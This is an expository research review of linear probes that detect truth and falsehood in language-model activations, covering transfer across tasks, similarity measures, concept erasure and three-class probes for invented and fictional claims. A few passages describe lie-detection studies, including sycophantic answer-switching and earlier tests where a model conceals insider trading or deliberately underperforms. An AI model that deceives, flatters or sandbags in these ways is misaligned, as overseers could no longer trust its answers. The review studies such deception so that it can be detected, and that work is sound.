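In six models of about 3 to 13 billion parameters, this procedure found from 35 truth neurons (Qwen2.5-3B) to 655 (OLMo-2-7B). The count doesn't grow with model size, and Llama-3.1-8B had only 37. Li and colleagues set the threshold for "strongest" by hand for each model, so the counts are weak evidence of how the models differ. Most layers had few truth neurons or none. The neurons clustered in the middle layers, with a smaller concentration in later ones, roughly where linear probes for simple facts do well. Setting these neurons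 to zero lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA in all six models, by 1 to 19 percentage points.

A neuron is selected if it helps the model choose the right letter on a two-option test, which is a narrower criterion than the name suggests. The neuron might carry information about truth, or it might help the model compare options or turn a choice into an answer. Li and colleagues did not test whether the neurons distinguish true statements from false ones when the model reads the statements without a question, as the probes in the other studies do.

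## Does a truth classifier trained on one dataset work on others?

Probes trained on short statements about several topics usually work on statements about a new topic. Researchers disagree about how well they work when the task also changes, for example from statements about cities to answers to mathematics problems. Some report that varied training data yields a single direction that separates true from false in most tasks. Others report that each kind of task has its own direction, so a probe for one is nearly useless on another. They also disagree about what a failed transfer proves and how to measure whether two directions are alike.

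### Training on many datasets at once

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* that a probe trained on one dataset can fail badly on others. They trained probes on the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, using only TruthfulQA, a set of questions that attract popular wrong answers. A logistic-regression probe reached 82% accuracy on held-out TruthfulQA questions but averaged 54% on eight other datasets. A difference-of-means probe averaged 51% on those datasets, and asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63%.

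They then collected 49 datasets and sorted them into 17 types of task, from trivia questions to summaries of news articles. Each dataset needed both correct and incorrect examples, so where one had no wrong answers, they altered the right ones or had a GPT model write convincing false ones. They trained probes on 41 datasets from 14 types of task and tested them on eight datasets from the other three. Average accuracy rose to 69% for logistic regression and 70% for difference of means, compared with 65% for asking the model. Training on more types of task generally raised accuracy. Using more examples from each dataset barely helped, and ten did about as well as 800.

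This is modest evidence for something general. The difference-of-means probe scored 83% on one set of science questions but only 59% on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. On Mistral-7B it averaged 77%, well ahead of the alternatives, but on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 it averaged 74%, against 73% for just asking the model. Liu and colleagues tested each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention blocks, then kept the heads that worked best on each training dataset and joined their outputs into one long vector. A probe on such a vector can combine different cues from across the model, so its success is weaker evidence for one shared direction than the word "universal" suggests.

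Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, also found good transfer from much simpler training data. They trained four kinds of probe on single-fact statements about six topics, some affirmative and some negated. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. When they replaced the model's parameters with random numbers as a control, the probes' AUROC on held-out statements about animals fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, so the probes were detecting something the model had learned in training.

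The probes transferred to pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or", and did better on "and" for three of the topics. The joined statements reused facts from the training data, so this tested transfer to a new logical form but not to new facts. The probes also transferred to MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and to TriviaQA, which has trivia questions. On MMLU, they generally ranked answers better than probes trained on MMLU itself. This suggests that exam questions and simple statements share a truth direction, and that simple statements reveal it more cleanly.

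Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer, which is a low bar. By that standard, transfer from affirmative to negated statements improved with model capability, from none of the six topics in Llama-2-7B to all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Their practical test on trivia questions better shows how useful the probes are. They sampled 20 answers to each question, of which 55% were correct overall, and kept those that a probe rated more likely true than false. This left 80% of the answers, 64% of them correct, so the probe kept about 93% of the correct answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones.

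### Separate directions for separate tasks

Most of the evidence for separate directions comes from probes that judge whether a model's own answer is right. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in the free-form answers of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using ten datasets that included trivia, mathematics and film reviews. Errors were easiest to detect at the tokens of the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". On trivia questions, moving the probe from the last token of the reply to the last token of the exact answer raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

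Even these better probes transferred only between tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. On other tasks they did no better than a score computed from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, and sometimes they did worse. Orgad and colleagues concluded that models encode several distinct notions of truth.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, looked for a geometric explanation. They trained logistic-regression probes on seven question-answering datasets with three models of up to 8 billion parameters, and compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity:

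$$\cos(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top w_B}{\|w_A\|\,\|w_B\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two probe directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Most pairs of probes had a cosine below 0.5. Probes for three sets of general-knowledge questions worked on one another's data, and the most similar pair had a cosine above 0.7. Probes for biology and mathematics transferred poorly. Across all pairs, the correlation between cosine and transfer was 0.59.

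Two random directions in Azizian and colleagues' 3,584-dimensional space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. They describe cosines below 0.5 as near-orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.4 would indicate a good deal of shared structure.

They also trained sparse probes, using a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that pushes most weights to exactly zero. Most pairs of sparse probes had less than 15% of their non-zero weights in common. However, when several numbers in an activation carry the same information, this penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so two sparse probes can use different numbers to detect the same information.

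Their tests of combined training are more persuasive. For each task, they trained a probe on the other six, and its AUROC was well below that of a probe trained on the task itself. A probe restricted to combinations of the other six tasks' directions also did worse than the task's own probe, as did a more flexible classifier with 16 small neural networks and a mechanism for choosing among them.

These results may be worse than Bao and colleagues' because the labels describe different things. A model that has learned the relevant facts can easily identify "Paris is in Italy" as false. A model's own wrong answers are usually plausible given what it has learned, so the probe has to detect something closer to missing knowledge or difficulty. There is little reason to expect a missing date and a mistake in long division to produce similar activations.

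This can't be the whole explanation, because separate directions also appear when the model reads answers that others supplied. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) studied five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, the researchers subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one, then averaged the differences. The resulting direction scored new answers to the same kind of question well. On TruthfulQA, it picked the right answer 72% to 81% of the time, compared with 29% to 40% when choosing by the answer's probability.

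In two of the smaller models, the directions for school science questions (the ARC dataset), MMLU and TruthfulQA had pairwise cosines between −0.15 and 0.15. The science direction beat the probability baseline by 6 to 20 points on related MMLU subjects but failed on TruthfulQA. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this failure to the low cosines. But the cosine between the science and MMLU directions was also low, and the science direction still partly transferred to MMLU.

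Poulis and colleagues tested probes, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on statements that varied in difficulty but not in subject matter. At layer 25, a probe trained on single statements about cities transferred well to negated statements and to pairs joined by "and", but did much worse on the counting statements about five cities. Training on a harder task, the two-city version of the counting statements, didn't fix this. That probe had an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city version, against 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city version. The researchers suspect the two-city version has a shortcut, since a model can check both cities without counting.

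Arithmetic showed a similar pattern. A probe trained on equations with one operation had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest kinds of city statement, but did much worse on equations with two or three operations, even though their wording was closer to its training data. This fits the idea that simple facts and simple sums share a truth direction, which becomes harder to find when the model has to keep track of intermediate results. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule out an effect of length.

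Adding a question to the prompt also affects how well a probe transfers. With "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, a probe trained on two-operation equations transferred to city statements with an AUROC of 0.96. Without the question, transfer was weak. For simple city statements, probes trained with the question were almost orthogonal to those trained without it, but probes trained with differently worded questions were closely aligned.

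### What a failed transfer does and does not prove

A probe's failure on a new task doesn't necessarily mean that the model represents truth differently there. For example, probes trained only on affirmative statements can fail on negated ones even though some direction works for both.

A probe that works on every dataset doesn't prove that the model has a single truth direction either. Suppose each activation is a pair of numbers. In trivia questions, true answers are at (1,0) and false ones at (−1,0), while in arithmetic, true answers are at (0,1) and false ones at (0,−1). A probe trained on trivia points along (1,0) and scores every arithmetic answer 0, so it can't tell true from false there. A probe trained on both tasks points along (1,1) and scores every true answer 1 and every false answer −1, so it works perfectly on both, even though truth lies along a different direction in each.

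Azizian and colleagues trained one probe on all seven tasks. It did about as well as a probe made by adding together seven separately trained probes, and only slightly worse than the separate probes did on their own tasks. They interpret this as evidence that the seven directions are independent and don't interfere with one another. But someone who believes in a general truth direction could cite the same probe as an example of one.

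A probe's score on tasks missing from its training data is a better test. On this test, Liu and colleagues got a moderately positive result and Azizian and colleagues got a negative one. Liu and colleagues trained on 41 datasets and found that variety was what helped, so the six that Azizian and colleagues used may be too few. The two groups also used different labels and probed different parts of the model, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

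A failed transfer can also have simpler causes. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with the boundary fixed at a score of zero. A uniform shift in the scores can lower that accuracy but would not change an AUROC, so it cannot explain the transfer failures that Azizian and colleagues measured by AUROC. The activations may also hold little truth information that a linear probe could find. Poulis and colleagues' probe trained on the harder task scored 0.82, which shows that the activations did hold such information in that case.

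Azizian and colleagues adjusted a probe's threshold on the training tasks, aiming for it to accept at most 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. With the ordinary threshold, it accepted 34% on average, but 69% or more in the worst fifth of the tests. Their most cautious method lowered the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of correct answers.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

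Ying and colleagues proposed that both sides are partly right. Under their truthfulness spectrum hypothesis, a model's activations contain some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in only one, and many that work in several. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with a new dataset, FLEED, named after its five kinds of truth: fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional.

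| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
| Logical | 99 < 100. | 99 < 90. |
| Fictional | Captain America's real name is Steve Rogers. | Captain America's real name is Tony Stark. |
| Ethical | "I told the jury the correct information": not wrong | "I told the jury the correct information": wrong |

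For every kind of claim except ethical, they had another language model write true claims and then falsify them by adding "not", changing a number or swapping a name. After removing poor examples by hand, they had about 600 true and 600 false claims of each kind. They presented each claim as the model's reply to a request for a fact. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset of short descriptions of actions, and the model's reply said whether each action was wrong.

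They also built two datasets of lies. One, the sycophancy dataset, consists of replies in which the model switched its answer to agree with an expert user. Each lie has a matched control with the same question and biography, in which the user favours the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so agreement alone does not distinguish lies from controls. Llama-3.3-70B switched its answer on only 8.5% of the questions, and less often when its first answer was correct or confident.

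The expectation-inverted dataset pairs ordinary true and false statements with the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". It labels the false statements honest because they follow the instruction, and the true ones lies because they violate it. This is an odd definition of lying, since someone who is told to play a liar and says that Paris is in France has disobeyed the instruction but hasn't deceived anyone about Paris.

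Probes trained and tested on the same dataset had AUROCs above 0.95, and the table gives the pattern of transfer.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five kinds of truth | Another of the five | Generally high (0.99 from definitional to empirical) |
| One of the five kinds of truth | Either kind of lie | About 0.55 |
| Sycophantic lying | The five kinds of truth | Poor (0.60 on definitional) |
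| Expectation-inverted lying | The five kinds of truth | About 0.28 |
| All domains together | Each domain | About as good as the best single probe |

Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth worked well on the others, even though the five share little subject matter, but two details of the method may have helped. The same language model wrote four of the five sets of claims and could have left similar traces in its false versions. Ying and colleagues also chose the layer and type of probe that transferred best within FLEED, which makes those scores slightly too high. Probes trained on FLEED also worked on some earlier tests of goal-directed deception, in which a model conceals insider trading, deliberately underperforms or plays a dishonest role.

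The sycophancy failure is surprising because a probe that detected false answers in general should have succeeded on one version of the dataset. In that version, Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so every sycophantic reply is wrong and every control reply is right. None of the probes from the other domains separated the two. The information was present in the activations, because a probe trained on sycophantic replies worked almost perfectly on new ones. Sycophantic replies also differ from FLEED claims in that the truth of a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" depends on a question several lines earlier.

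On expectation-inverted lies, a probe that detected only whether a statement was true would rank the examples backwards, with an AUROC near 0. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither the truth of the statement nor whether it followed the instruction. The instruction to be dishonest may change the activations so that the direction learned from ordinary claims no longer applies. A probe trained on the inverted labels scored 0.28 on FLEED, which suggests it had partly learned truth with the sign reversed.

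Ying and colleagues take the success of the jointly trained probe as proof that domain-general directions exist. This is correct if a domain-general direction is any direction that separates true from false statements in every domain. But the joint probe was trained on both kinds of lie, so its success does not show that it would detect a new kind. Its direction might also be a sum of narrower directions, as in the trivia and arithmetic example, a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise.

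### Measuring whether two directions are alike

Ying and colleagues also argued that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare probes, because it counts every dimension of the activations equally. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model has 8,192 numbers in each residual-stream vector, but in their data the activations varied mostly along fewer than 200 directions. A probe's weights in the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on its scores, yet they can dominate the cosine. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

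$$\mathrm{Cos}_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

This is the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. Suppose probe A has the direction (1,5) and probe B the direction (1,−5). Their ordinary cosine is

$$\frac{1\cdot 1 + 5\cdot(-5)}{\sqrt{26}\,\sqrt{26}} = \frac{-24}{26} \approx -0.92,$$

so they seem almost opposite. Now suppose the first number in the activations has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, with no correlation between them. The weighted cosine is

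$$\frac{100\cdot 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 5\cdot(-5)}{\sqrt{100+25}\,\sqrt{100+25}} = \frac{75}{125} = 0.6.$$

Four texts with exactly these variances show why the second figure is more informative.

| Activation | Score from probe A | Score from probe B |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 15 | 5 |
| (10, −1) | 5 | 15 |
| (−10, 1) | −5 | −15 |
| (−10, −1) | −15 | −5 |

Both probes give positive scores to the first two texts and negative scores to the last two. If the first two are true, both probes classify every text correctly, despite an ordinary cosine of −0.92. The correlation between the two columns of scores always equals the weighted cosine, here 0.6, because $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ is the covariance of the two probes' scores and the square roots in the denominator are their standard deviations.

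Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC ($R^2 = 0.98$), while the ordinary cosine accounted for 56%. Ying and colleagues also simulated five kinds of data, some with heavy-tailed or skewed distributions. The weighted cosine's $R^2$ was at least 0.957 for all five, while the ordinary cosine's ranged from 0.012 to 0.553.

They leave the theory behind this relationship to future work, but part of it follows from the formula. Suppose probe B is the best least-squares fit to the labels $y$ in the test domain, and let $s_A$ and $s_B$ be the two probes' scores on the test texts. Then

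$$\mathrm{corr}(s_A, y) = \mathrm{Cos}_\Sigma(w_A, w_B)\cdot \mathrm{corr}(s_B, y).$$

If B's scores have a correlation of 0.9 with the labels and the weighted cosine is 0.6, A's scores have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the weighted cosine is 0, A does no better than chance, and if it is negative, A tends to rank false statements above true ones. Ying and colleagues used logistic regression, so the equation holds only approximately for their probes.

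Computing the weighted cosine requires a probe trained on the target domain, and therefore labelled examples from that domain. A researcher who has those examples could test the first probe on them directly, so the measure is of limited use for predicting transfer. It does help explain transfer, which depends on whether the two probes order the test texts in the same way.

This weakens one part of the case for separate directions. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues and Armstrong and colleagues reported don't show that the directions differ in a way that affects classification, because most pairs of domains in Ying and colleagues' data had ordinary cosines near zero, including pairs with excellent transfer. The failed transfers are still evidence for separate directions. If the weighted cosine follows transfer as closely elsewhere as it does in Ying and colleagues' data, it would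 also be low for Azizian and colleagues' biology and mathematics probes.

### Removing directions one at a time

To look for general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations and checked what was left. Their first method trains a probe on all domains together, takes its direction $v$ (scaled to length 1) and deletes that component from every activation:

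$$h' = h - (v^\top h)\, v.$$

Once the first probe's direction is removed from the activations, a second probe trained on what remains has to use a direction at right angles to the first, and the process repeats. The first direction classified every domain with an accuracy of at least 0.85, and the next four also did well in every domain.

Repeatedly deleting the probe's direction and training a new probe is more informative than training a single joint probe. In the trivia and arithmetic example, deleting (1,1) moves the true trivia answers to (0.5,−0.5) and the true arithmetic answers to (−0.5,0.5), which point in opposite directions, so no second probe could work for both tasks. Five successful rounds mean that the activations hold truth information many times over, but that information could lie along truly general directions or along several directions specific to each domain.

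Ying and colleagues next removed the directions shared by subsets of the domains, then trained probes on one domain at a time. These probes remained accurate in their own domain but were near chance in most others. Their directions might encode a kind of truth specific to the domain, but they might just as well encode a quirk of how that dataset's false statements were written, so the probes need to be compared with text-only baselines.

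The second method, LEACE, makes the smallest change to the activations that stops any linear probe from predicting a chosen label. Ying and colleagues used it to erase one of the five kinds of truth, then trained new probes. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly in their own domains. If all five kinds relied on a single truth direction, erasing one would have disabled the rest. Before the erasure, probes had transferred well between the domains of the remaining kinds. Afterward, they transferred to some domains and failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased.

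To summarise these patterns, they modelled transfer as a sum over sets of domains that share directions:

$$P(A,B) \approx \sum_{c\,\ni\,A,\,B} w_{A,c}.$$

Here $P(A,B)$ is how far above chance a probe trained on A scores on B, $c$ is any set of domains that includes both, and $w_{A,c}$ is how much the probe relies on directions that only the domains in $c$ share. Erasing domain E removes the directions for every set that includes E. Suppose a definitional probe scores 0.45 above chance on empirical claims, but only 0.05 after logical truth is erased. Then most of what the definitional and empirical domains share must also be shared with logical truth.

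A fit designed to use as few sets as possible gave the most weight to sets of three to six domains, such as ethical, definitional and logical truth together. Neither the set of all domains nor the single-domain sets dominated. The fit treats AUROCs as simple sums, which is a strong assumption, so the sizes of these sets are a rough guide at best. The LEACE results are firmer, and they count against the simplest versions of both sides' claims. Steering experiments separately test whether the language model uses these directions.

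### Base models and chat models

A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Earlier research has linked post-training to sycophancy, so Ying and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of several models.

Ying and colleagues trained probes on the four FLEED kinds other than ethical and tested them on sycophantic lying. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, but 0.62 and 0.59, respectively, in the chat versions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama showed the same drop, and the probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models. They suggest that post-training moves the representation of sycophantic lying away from those of other kinds of falsehood, which might help explain why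 chat models are more sycophantic.

The drop is fairly consistent across the Llama models. In two Qwen models, it appeared only when the probes were trained with a much heavier penalty on large weights, so it depends partly on how the probes are fitted. The link to behaviour is more speculative, because the change in geometry could accompany more sycophancy without causing it. Even the AUROC of 0.74 on base models was far below what a probe trained on sycophantic replies could reach, so a detector for this kind of lie still needs examples of it.

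## How do truth classifiers handle fictional and invented things?

Truth classifiers handle fictional and invented things badly unless their training data includes such things. A probe trained only on true and false statements still classifies "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" as true or false, often confidently, although neither place exists. Probes with a third class, for statements that are neither true nor false, do much better. It is less clear what this third class captures, because the "neither" statements in the main datasets also contain names that the model has almost certainly never seen.

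"Fact versus fiction" can mean at least four things, and a probe for one need not work for another.

| Question | Example | What the label records |
|---|---|---|
| Is the claim true inside its story? | "Frodo carried the Ring." | True in *The Lord of the Rings* |
| Is a claim about a fictional thing true of the real world? | "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." | Neither, because there is no such city |
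| Is a claim about a name that nobody has heard of true? | "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." | Neither, because someone made up both names |
| Is the passage fiction? | A page of a novel against a newspaper report | The kind of writing, whatever its sentences claim |

A sentence can get different labels depending on whether we ask if it is true in the real world, true in a story, or part of a fictional text. "Frodo carried the Ring" is true in the novel, but as a claim about the real world it refers to nobody. The same sentence could appear in an encyclopedia, which is non-fiction, and a novel may mention that Paris is in France. Ying and colleagues' fictional claims, such as the one about Captain America's real name, concern truth inside a story, and probes trained on the other kinds of truth generally transferred well to them.

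### Adding a third class

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define their three classes by what a model has learned. A statement $\phi$ counts as true if the model's knowledge $K$ gives it enough support, and as false if $K$ gives its negation enough support. It is a neither statement if both kinds of support fall short of their thresholds:

$$P(\phi \mid K) < \zeta \quad\text{and}\quad P(\neg\phi \mid K) < \xi.$$

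A two-way probe assumes that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, so weak support for one counts as strong support for the other.

Suppose each activation has two numbers. True statements are near (3,0), false ones are near (−3,0), and statements about invented places are spread between (−2.5,6) and (2.5,6). A probe trained on the true and false statements scores each statement by its first number alone, because the second doesn't help separate them. It gives the statement at (2.5,6) a score of 2.5, almost as high as a typical true statement's, even though its activation is far from all the training data. Treating scores near 0 as "uncertain" would not flag this statement.

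To test this on real models, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built three datasets with 22,655 statements about cities and their countries, drugs and the diseases they treat, and the meanings of nouns. Each has affirmative and negated statements. For the statements that are neither true nor false, they needed names that no model could have learned, so they generated them with a Markov chain. This method splits real names into short overlapping pieces, counts how often each piece follows another, and strings pieces together into new names with similar spelling patterns. They then discarded any name they found to exist. Of 500 generated city names, 310 were absent from a geographical database, and a web search found no match for 219 of those. They paired the remaining names at random, which gave sentences such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia".

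Their method, sAwMIL, uses their bag-of-tokens training to fit three linear probes on each dataset. One separates true statements from everything else, one does the same for false statements, and one for neither statements. Another step, softmax regression, rescales the three scores into numbers $z_k$ and turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

If the rescaled scores for true, false and neither are 2, 0.5 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10.

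These probabilities may be too confident, so the method ends with conformal prediction, which uses a separate set of labelled statements to decide how far to trust them. For each possible label $y$, it computes how badly the label fits:

$$\mathrm{misfit}(y) = \frac{1 - (p_y - \max_{i\neq y} p_i)}{2}.$$

In the example, "true" has a misfit of 0.21, "false" 0.79 and "neither" 0.82. For each label, the researcher then finds the share of correct labels in the separate set that had at least as high a misfit. Suppose the shares are 40% for "true", 6% for "false" and 5% for "neither". With a cut-off of 10%, only "true" remains, so the method answers "true". If no label or several labels remain, it abstains.

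The procedure guarantees that the set of remaining labels includes the correct one at least 90% of the time on average. This holds only if new statements come from the same source as the separate set of statements, so the guarantee doesn't cover new topics. "Correct" here means matching the researchers' labels, which may differ from what the model knows.

The tests covered 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They compared the method with three two-way probes with conformal prediction added, which answered "neither" whenever the prediction set did not contain exactly one label. These probes often confidently classed "neither" statements as true or false, as in the example with two numbers. When asked directly, a model instead tended to favour one answer. The 14-billion-parameter chat version of Qwen-2.5, for instance, answered "false" too often.

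The two methods with three classes were sAwMIL and a support vector machine (a linear classifier that looks for the widest margin between classes) trained only on the last token. Both did much better on the kind of data they were trained on. Unlike sAwMIL, the support vector machine got worse when it had to score every token in the sentence. sAwMIL also transferred better to the other two datasets.

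### Why "true" and "false" are not opposite directions

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also compared the direction for "true" with the direction for "false". The cosine similarity would be about −1 if the model encoded the two as opposite ends of a single line, but it was less negative on every dataset. They also computed the effective rank of the pair, which is 1 when both directions lie on one line and 2 when they are at right angles and equally long. It was 1.93 for sAwMIL and 1.73 for the support vector machine. They conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as simple opposites.

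The conclusion does not quite follow, because the third class affects both directions. In the example above, truth and falsehood are exact mirror images, at (3,0) and (−3,0), and the neither statements have their average at (0,6). A difference-of-means probe for "true" subtracts the average of the other two groups:

$$(3,0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(-3,0)+(0,6)\big] = (4.5,\,-3).$$

The same calculation for "false" gives (−4.5, −3). The cosine between the two directions is

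$$\frac{-4.5\cdot 4.5 + 3\cdot 3}{4.5^2 + 3^2} = \frac{-11.25}{29.25} \approx -0.38,$$

far from −1, although truth and falsehood are perfectly symmetrical. Both probes lean away from the neither statements, and that shared lean makes them less opposed. With only two classes, the directions for "true" and "false" would be exact opposites by construction, whatever the model had learned.

Something similar may explain why sAwMIL's directions are less opposed than those of the support vector machine. In its last training step, sAwMIL counts most tokens as negative examples, including ordinary words such as "the" and "city", so its "true" and "false" probes both have to point away from those tokens.

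The linear probe for "neither" worked, so in these models the neither statements must be somewhere off the line between the true and the false ones. If their average lay on that line, at (0,0), the two directions in the example would be (4.5,0) and (−4.5,0), and no straight boundary could separate the neither statements from both other groups.

### A missing truth value or an unfamiliar name?

A probe can learn to recognise "neither" statements without representing truth. Every "neither" statement in the three datasets contains two invented names, and none of the true or false statements contains any, so a probe that detected unfamiliar names would get every "neither" statement right. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad sharpened this contrast in the medical data by removing real drugs and diseases whose names never appeared in several large collections of text. Testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't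 trained on doesn't show whether it relies on unfamiliar names, because the "neither" statements in all three datasets contain them.

By their own definition, this may not be a fault, because a "neither" statement is one that the model has no grounds to accept or reject, and it has no grounds to judge claims about names that were not in its training data. But then true statements about obscure places should sometimes count as "neither" too. Half of the cities in the data were sampled at random from those that have at least 30,000 inhabitants but are not among the 700 largest, and a 3-billion-parameter model may well have learned nothing about some of them. The data still labels these statements true or false, so the probe learns to classify them that way even though the model might not have learned the facts.

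The datasets label invented statements "neither", meaning neither true nor false, in both their affirmative and negated versions. But one could argue that "The city of Staakess is not located in Marbate" is true, because a city that doesn't exist isn't located anywhere.

Telling the two explanations apart would require statements for which they lead to different predictions. "The city of Riga is located in Marbate" contains an unfamiliar name but seems false, because Riga is in Latvia. An opinion such as "Riga is nicer than Tallinn" contains only familiar names but is arguably neither true nor false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad say that their invented statements stand in for missing knowledge, and that researchers should check them against more natural examples.

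### Famous fictional places

Claims about well-known fictional things are one test of a truth classifier, because the names are familiar but the claims are not about the real world. *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) added such claims to the three datasets. The fictional cities came from lists of places in books, films and games, and the medical terms from lists of fictional drugs and diseases. The nouns came from Roald Dahl's made-up words and from Dothraki and Na'vi, languages invented for *Game of Thrones* and *Avatar*. The fictional sentences followed the same templates as the real ones.

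In the first version of the study, Dies and colleagues measured the distance between the groups of activations in 16 models. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one group to reproduce the other. They computed it separately for each number in the activation and averaged the results.

| Distance from true statements to | Cities | Medicines | Nouns |
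|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Statements with invented names | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Statements about known fiction | 2.28 | 1.30 | 1.41 |
| Random activations with a similar average and spread | 1.37 | 1.30 | 1.09 |

Invented statements were almost as close to the true statements as false ones were, while fictional statements were several times further away. If a missing truth value had a large effect on the activations, invented and fictional statements should be at similar distances from the true ones. So the statements that are neither true nor false do not form one compact group. They could still share a direction that a probe can use, since a distance averaged over thousands of numbers may hide a small but consistent difference along one direction.

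Dies and colleagues attribute the pattern to familiarity, arguing that the models had a stable, distinct representation of the fictional names because those names had appeared in training stories. Spelling is another possible cause. Letter pairs had almost the same frequencies in the true, false and invented statements, but noticeably different frequencies in the fictional ones. Spelling probably isn't the main reason, though, because this difference was smallest for cities, where the fictional statements were furthest from the true ones in the models' activations.

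The revised version of the study has a better control for spelling. It adds a second set of invented names, generated from the letter patterns of the fictional names instead of the real ones. It also measures familiarity, by averaging the probability that the model gives to each token of a statement's key names:

$$\mathrm{Fam}(s) = \frac{1}{|O(s)|}\sum_{t_i \in O(s)} p(t_i \mid t_{<i}).$$

Here $O(s)$ is the set of those tokens, and $t_{<i}$ is the text before token $i$. If a name has two tokens with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9, its familiarity is 0.5. True and false statements generally scored highest, fictional ones came next, and both sets of invented statements scored lowest in nearly all models.

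By this measure, the invented names are harder to predict, but predictability is only a rough proxy for whether a name appeared in the training data. After "Spring", the token "field" is easy to predict whether or not the model has learned anything about the town. Fictional statements about cities often name real places, such as the Pacific Ocean, which may raise the statements' scores. A small model's training data also probably contained little Dothraki.

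### Retraining the probe with changed labels

Dies and colleagues used their three kinds of statement to test how stable a model's notion of truth is. They trained a sAwMIL probe to separate true statements from everything else, relabelled one of the other groups as "true", and retrained the probe on the same activations. Then they checked which true statements changed classification. A true statement that the first probe accepted and the second rejected is a retraction.

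In the first version, relabelling the invented statements caused the most changes.

| Group relabelled as "true" | Cities: share of verdicts changed | Medicines | Nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements with invented names | 4.8% | 12.2% | 40.6% |
| Statements about known fiction | 1.1% | 1.3% | 8.2% |
| Random activations | 2.8% | 4.2% | 7.3% |

For nouns, the first probe accepted 6,915 true statements across the 16 models. After the invented statements were relabeled as true, the new probe rejected 3,233 of those 6,915, a retraction rate of about 47%. Dies and colleagues concluded that unfamiliar claims expose a weakness in how models represent truth.

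The revised version covers 21 models of about 3 to 72 billion parameters and reports much lower retraction rates for the probe. The median rate across models was below 0.08 in all three domains and below 0.02 in the most stable one, and individual models almost never exceeded 0.10. For medicines and nouns, relabelling the invented statements still often caused more retractions than relabelling the fictional ones, but the effect is now small, and the early figure of 40% is best disregarded. The revision changed both the models and the data, so the drop has no single obvious cause.

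Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers. They gave each model a list of statements to take as true, drawn from those that counted as true under the changed labels. They then asked it to judge real facts and compared its answers with those it gave without the list. When the list included invented statements, the median model stopped accepting about half of the true statements it had previously accepted. The ranking of the groups was much the same with shorter lists of 20 or 50 statements, and when they used lists of ordinary true statements as the comparison.

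The two tests give very different results because only one changes the model's input. A list in the prompt gives the model new information and might lead it to treat the text as unreliable or imaginary. Relabelling changes only the probe's training labels, so the model's activations stay the same. Dies and colleagues base their test on the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's theory that rational beliefs should survive small changes in evidence. The prompting test fits that theory fairly well, but the probe test fits it less well because the model gets no new evidence.

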